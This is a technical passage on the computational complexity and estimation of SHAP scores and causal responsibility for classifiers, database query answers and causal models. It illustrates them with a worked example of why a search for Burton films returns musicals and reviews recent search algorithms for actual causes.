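Both scores are tractable for a decision tree. SHAP with independent features is tractable because every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the tree's output is a sum with one term per leaf. SHAP is additive, so a program can score each term separately. An input reaches a leaf if it meets one condition for each feature on the path. Since the features are independent, the probability of reaching the leaf is the product of the probabilities of meeting each condition. Expanding a polynomial gives the sum of these products over all coalitions of a given size, without listing the coalitions.

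Responsibility is even simpler to compute. Each leaf with the opposite output has a list of features whose values in the instance break a condition on the path to that leaf. Changing just these features is enough to reach the leaf, and any other change that reaches it must include them all. The minimal change sets are the lists that don't contain another list. A tree has at most as many of these sets as it has leaves, although Biradar and colleagues note that a general model can have exponentially many.

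SHAP remains tractable for some circuits that are more compact than trees. In a deterministic and decomposable circuit, the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, and at most one input of an OR gate can be 1 at a time, so probabilities multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates. In their survey of Shapley values in databases, Bertossi and colleagues describe a polynomial-time algorithm that computes these values using such circuits.

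A similar pass through the circuit gives part of the answer for responsibility. Suppose that the output is 0 and that the circuit has negations only at its inputs. Each input gets the number 0 if it is already true and 1 if a feature has to change to make it true. Adding these numbers at AND gates and taking the smallest at OR gates gives the fewest changes that make the output 1, and so the highest responsibility of any feature. This pass doesn't give the other features' scores, because a minimal change set containing a particular feature must have no smaller subset that also makes the output 1. Responsibility may therefore be harder to compute than ordinary SHAP on some circuits, as the repaired Shapley scores are.

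### Estimating the scores by sampling

When exact SHAP is infeasible to compute, sampling can estimate it. Each draw takes a random order of the features and a random background input, and records how much the output changes when the chosen feature joins those before it in the order. For a binary classifier, this change lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of about 74,000 draws is then within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability, regardless of the number of features.

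This is an additive guarantee, which is weak for small scores. In the earlier OR of ten features, each SHAP score was 1/10,240 with a uniform background, so estimates with an error of 0.01 are useless for comparing them. A multiplicative guarantee would limit the error to a percentage of the score. But Bertossi and colleagues report a proof by Arenas and colleagues that, under standard assumptions, no efficient sampling method can give this guarantee for SHAP, even on monotone formulas that are an OR of two-feature ANDs. Ranking features by SHAP score is probably intractable for simple monotone formulas too.

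Computing responsibility requires a different kind of search. With 20 binary features, there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ coalitions. The table shows how many contingencies the search must try for one feature.

| Changes in the contingency | Number of contingencies | Responsibility if one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 171 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 92,378 | 1/10 |

Only 1,350 inputs differ from the instance in one, two or three features. Running the classifier on all of them finds every responsibility of 1/3 or more and shows that the other features have a responsibility of at most 1/4. The advantage disappears if the smallest contingency is large, because there are 262,144 contingencies with nine changes or fewer. It also shrinks when features have many values. With ten values per feature, 846,630 inputs differ from the instance in at most three features. The same growth slowed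 RESP on finely divided data.

Random sampling, as in Probabilistic Causal Impact, can miss the only contingency that makes a feature a cause. Suppose a classifier with 20 features outputs 1 for every input except one, which differs from the instance in exactly the first three features. Each of these three has responsibility 1/3. For the first feature, a random subset of the other 19 is the right contingency with probability 1 in 524,288, so 74,000 draws would miss it about 87% of the time and give an estimate of 0, which is wrong by 1/3. An estimate of 0 for the feature's SHAP score would be well within the guarantee, because the true score with a uniform background is about 0.0003.

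Sampling is therefore suited to an average, and trying small sets first is suited to a minimum.

### Why a search for Burton returns musicals

Databases are a good test case because researchers have worked out when each score is tractable. The rows of the database, called tuples, take the place of features, and the outcome is that a query returns a certain answer. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues adapted responsibility to this setting in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010). The user decides which tuples are possible causes (endogenous) and which to take as given (exogenous). The responsibility of an endogenous tuple is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other endogenous tuples to delete before the answer depends on that tuple.

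The example is a query for the genres of all films by directors named Burton in the IMDB film database. The user has Tim Burton in mind and is surprised to see "Musical" among the answers. Three directors named Burton have made musicals: Tim made *Sweeney Todd*, David made two others and Humphrey made three. Only the director and film tuples are endogenous.

*Sweeney Todd* becomes decisive after two deletions, the tuples for David and Humphrey, so its responsibility is 1/3. For *Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey's films, the smallest contingency has four deletions, the tuples for his two other films and those for David and Tim, so its responsibility is 1/5.

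For the Shapley value, the endogenous tuples are the players. A coalition is worth 1 if the query returns "Musical" when the database contains only that coalition and the exogenous tuples, and 0 otherwise. A minimal support is a set of endogenous tuples that gives the answer and contains no unnecessary tuple. Here, each minimal support consists of one director and one of his films.

| Tuple | Responsibility | Shapley value | Minimal supports containing it |
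|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey Burton | 1/3 | 0.271 | 3 |
| David Burton | 1/3 | 0.204 | 2 |
| Tim Burton | 1/3 | 0.112 | 1 |
| *Sweeney Todd* (Tim) | 1/3 | 0.112 | 1 |
| *Let's Fall in Love* and *The Melody Lingers On* (David), each | 1/4 | 0.075 | 1 |
| *Candide*, *Flight* and *Manon Lescaut* (Humphrey), each | 1/5 | 0.051 | 1 |

Meliou and colleagues consider *Sweeney Todd* the most interesting tuple because it is the only musical by the director the user had in mind. They also want the three directors near the top, because their tuples show that the name was ambiguous. Responsibility puts all four tuples at the top. The Shapley value ranks Humphrey first, because any one of three films is enough to make his tuple count, and it ranks *Sweeney Todd* below the two directors the user wasn't thinking of. Both scores rank *Sweeney Todd* first among the films.

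### Which queries are tractable

Researchers usually measure how the time needed to compute such scores grows with the size of the database, keeping the query fixed. Most results concern conjunctive queries, which find tuples that match on shared values, such as the same film number in two tables. A query has a self-join if it uses the same table more than once.

Meliou and colleagues prove that finding the causes takes polynomial time for every conjunctive query, and that an ordinary database query can retrieve them. The problem is far easier than for a Boolean formula because a fixed query has only polynomially many combinations of tuples that could produce the answer. An exogenous tuple can prevent another tuple from being a cause. If one combination consists of $a$ and $b$, and another of $b$ and an exogenous tuple, then $b$ is enough by itself and $a$ is not a cause.

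For queries without self-joins, responsibility can be computed in polynomial time if the query is linear, meaning that its tables can be ordered so that those sharing any given variable are next to each other. For other queries without self-joins, computing responsibility is NP-hard. The Burton query is linear because its tables can be ordered as director, director–film link, film and genre.

The algorithm for linear queries uses maximum flow, a standard method for finding the fewest links to cut to block every route through a network. In the Burton example, each route runs through a director and then one of his films. To score *Manon Lescaut*, the algorithm removes the film, protects Humphrey's tuple from deletion, and finds the fewest deletions that block all the remaining routes. It needs 4 deletions, so the film's responsibility is 1/5. If a film has several directors, the algorithm repeats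 this for each one and uses the smallest number of deletions.

Livshits and colleagues found the corresponding division for the Shapley value, as Bertossi and colleagues report in their survey. A query without self-joins is tractable if it is hierarchical, meaning that for any two variables, either the tables that use one include all those that use the other, or no table uses both. The Burton query isn't hierarchical, because the director number appears in the director and link tables while the film number appears in the link, film and genre tables. The nine tuples above were easy to score because each film has only one director, but a large database in which many films have several directors would be hard to score.

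| Query without self-joins | Exact responsibility | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear but not hierarchical, such as the Burton query | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Neither, such as $R(x,y),S(y,z),T(z,x)$ | NP-hard | #P-hard |

Every hierarchical query is also linear, because the groups of tables that share a variable are either nested or separate, so the tables can be ordered to keep each group together. For queries without self-joins, responsibility is therefore tractable whenever the Shapley value is.

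A union of conjunctive queries returns an answer if any of its conjunctive queries does. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) notes that finding causes is still tractable for unions, but that deciding whether a tuple's responsibility exceeds a given bound is NP-complete. Deutch and colleagues showed that the Shapley value is no harder to compute than the probability that the query succeeds when each tuple is present independently with some probability, so it is tractable for every union for which that probability is.

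Responsibility is easier to compute for a missing answer than for one the query returned. The candidate causes are tuples whose addition could produce the answer, and Meliou and colleagues show that computing their responsibility takes polynomial time for every conjunctive query. A contingency never needs more added tuples than the query has tables, so a program can try every set of tuples up to that size.

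Sampling works better for tuples than for SHAP. Livshits and colleagues proved that sampling can estimate the Shapley value with a multiplicative guarantee for all unions of conjunctive queries. This is possible because non-zero values can't be very small. In the Burton example, each film adds 1 to the coalition that contains only its director. With nine players, that coalition has a weight of 1/72, so no film can score less. The bound shrinks only polynomially as the database grows. Some queries with negation have no such bound, and at least one of them has no efficient multiplicative estimate under standard assumptions.

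Responsibility has a cruder approximation for a fixed union of queries. The algorithm chooses one support to preserve so that the tuple being scored stays decisive. It then repeatedly finds another support that still produces the answer without that tuple, and deletes every tuple in it that isn't also in the preserved support. If supports have at most $m$ tuples, this deletes at most $m$ times as many tuples as necessary. With supports of four tuples, a responsibility of 1/3 might come out as low as 1/9, which is too inaccurate for most rankings.

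### Scores based on minimal supports

*Shapley Revisited* avoids the heavy computation of the usual Shapley value by using the scores mentioned earlier, which sum size-based weights over minimal sets, here the minimal supports. These scores take polynomial time to compute for every fixed union of conjunctive queries, because a minimal support has no more tuples than the largest query in the union has tables. If the query is also part of the input, computing the scores is #P-hard again, even for conjunctive queries whose tables connect without cycles. It takes polynomial time for those queries if they also have no self-joins.

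Each of these scores is the Shapley value of a different game, in which a coalition's value is the sum of the amounts assigned to the minimal supports it contains. Shapley's rule splits each amount equally among the tuples in that support. Much of the computation needed for the usual Shapley value therefore comes from giving each coalition a value of 1 or 0 for the answer as a whole.

Livshits and Kimelfeld found the same effect when they used Shapley values to identify the tuples that make a database inconsistent. Their constraints require tuples that agree on some columns to agree on others. For example, two addresses with the same postcode must have the same city. If a coalition of tuples is worth 1 when it violates any constraint and 0 otherwise, computing the Shapley value is intractable for some pairs of constraints. If a coalition is instead worth the number of conflicting pairs it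 contains, each tuple's Shapley value is half the number of tuples it conflicts with, which can be counted in polynomial time.

The new scores also don't depend on unrelated tuples, as the usual Shapley value does, which *Shapley Revisited* considers a drawback. Deleting Humphrey raises the Shapley value of *Sweeney Todd* from 0.112 to 0.2 and its responsibility from 1/3 to 1/2, but leaves its minimal-support score unchanged. However, this independence loses information. All six supports in the example have two tuples, so no choice of weights can rank *Sweeney Todd* above *Manon Lescaut*. A user who wants to know how close the answer came to depending on one film would do better with responsibility, which is also tractable for this query.

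### Faster searches for actual causes

For causal models with several layers, recent algorithms use the modified definition, in which a contingency only freezes variables at their actual values. Checking a single-variable cause is then in NP, since a program can test a proposed contingency with one run of the model. Larger causes also need a check that no smaller part works. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, present an algorithm, TrAC, that lists every actual cause and returns no false ones. It works backwards from the outcome:

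1. Assume that the outcome did not happen, and trace back through the equations to find all combinations of values that are compatible with this.
2. Generate sets of variables to intervene on. Start from the outcome and repeatedly replace a variable with those that directly affect it, or keep it.
3. Split each set into a candidate cause and a group of frozen variables, and look up whether some compatible combination has the frozen variables at their actual values.
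4. Discard any candidate with a smaller part that also passes.

In the rock-throwing model, the set containing Suzy's throw and Billy's hit passes step 3 when Billy's hit is frozen, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The only other cause is her rock hitting the bottle.

Each variable that affects the outcome can be in the cause, frozen, or left alone, so $a$ such variables need up to $3^a$ lookups. With 14 variables, that is almost 4.8 million. Woydt and colleagues consider the method practical for models with up to 15 variables. They point out that the number of lookups doesn't depend on how many values each variable has. An explicit list of compatible combinations can grow with the number of values, and could contain up to $10^{15}$ entries for 15 variables with ten values each.

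They also claim that no earlier method could list all actual causes with a guarantee. The method by Strobel and colleagues, also from 2026, does so for neural networks with Boolean inputs and finished cases with up to 28 variables. TrAC covers a wider range of causal models but has to trace the equations backwards, which would be difficult for a large network.

The complete list can also be used to compute degrees of responsibility, as with Strobel and colleagues' method. If TrAC tests smaller sets first, the first successful test for each cause identifies its smallest contingency.

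In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) give up the guarantee in exchange for polynomial time. Their basic algorithm uses beam search, which keeps and extends only a limited number of promising candidates at each step. It needs a simulator or some other way to test interventions, and a heuristic that estimates how close each intervention comes to preventing the outcome. Keeping more candidates makes the search slower but more thorough.

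A second algorithm uses the causal graph to divide the search into smaller problems, and Reyd and colleagues prove that this division preserves the set of causes. A third, for models with random outcomes, runs more simulations of the interventions whose effects are still uncertain. The additions improved the basic search in most tests on an enlarged Boolean system, its non-Boolean and random variants, and small random models, though the basic search sometimes did better when causes had only one variable.

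The main weakness is the heuristic, which Reyd and colleagues acknowledge users have to design for each problem. For a classifier, the predicted probability would be a natural choice. It would not help with the earlier classifier, whose output changes only when three particular features change together, if the probability also stays constant until all three change. The search would then have no basis for keeping the right pair of features among its candidates.

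A search that misses some causes can make responsibility scores too low or too high. A feature's score is too low if the search misses the smallest cause that contains it. If the search misses a one-feature cause but finds a larger set that contains that feature, the larger set may be mistaken for a minimal cause, and the irrelevant features in it then get positive scores.
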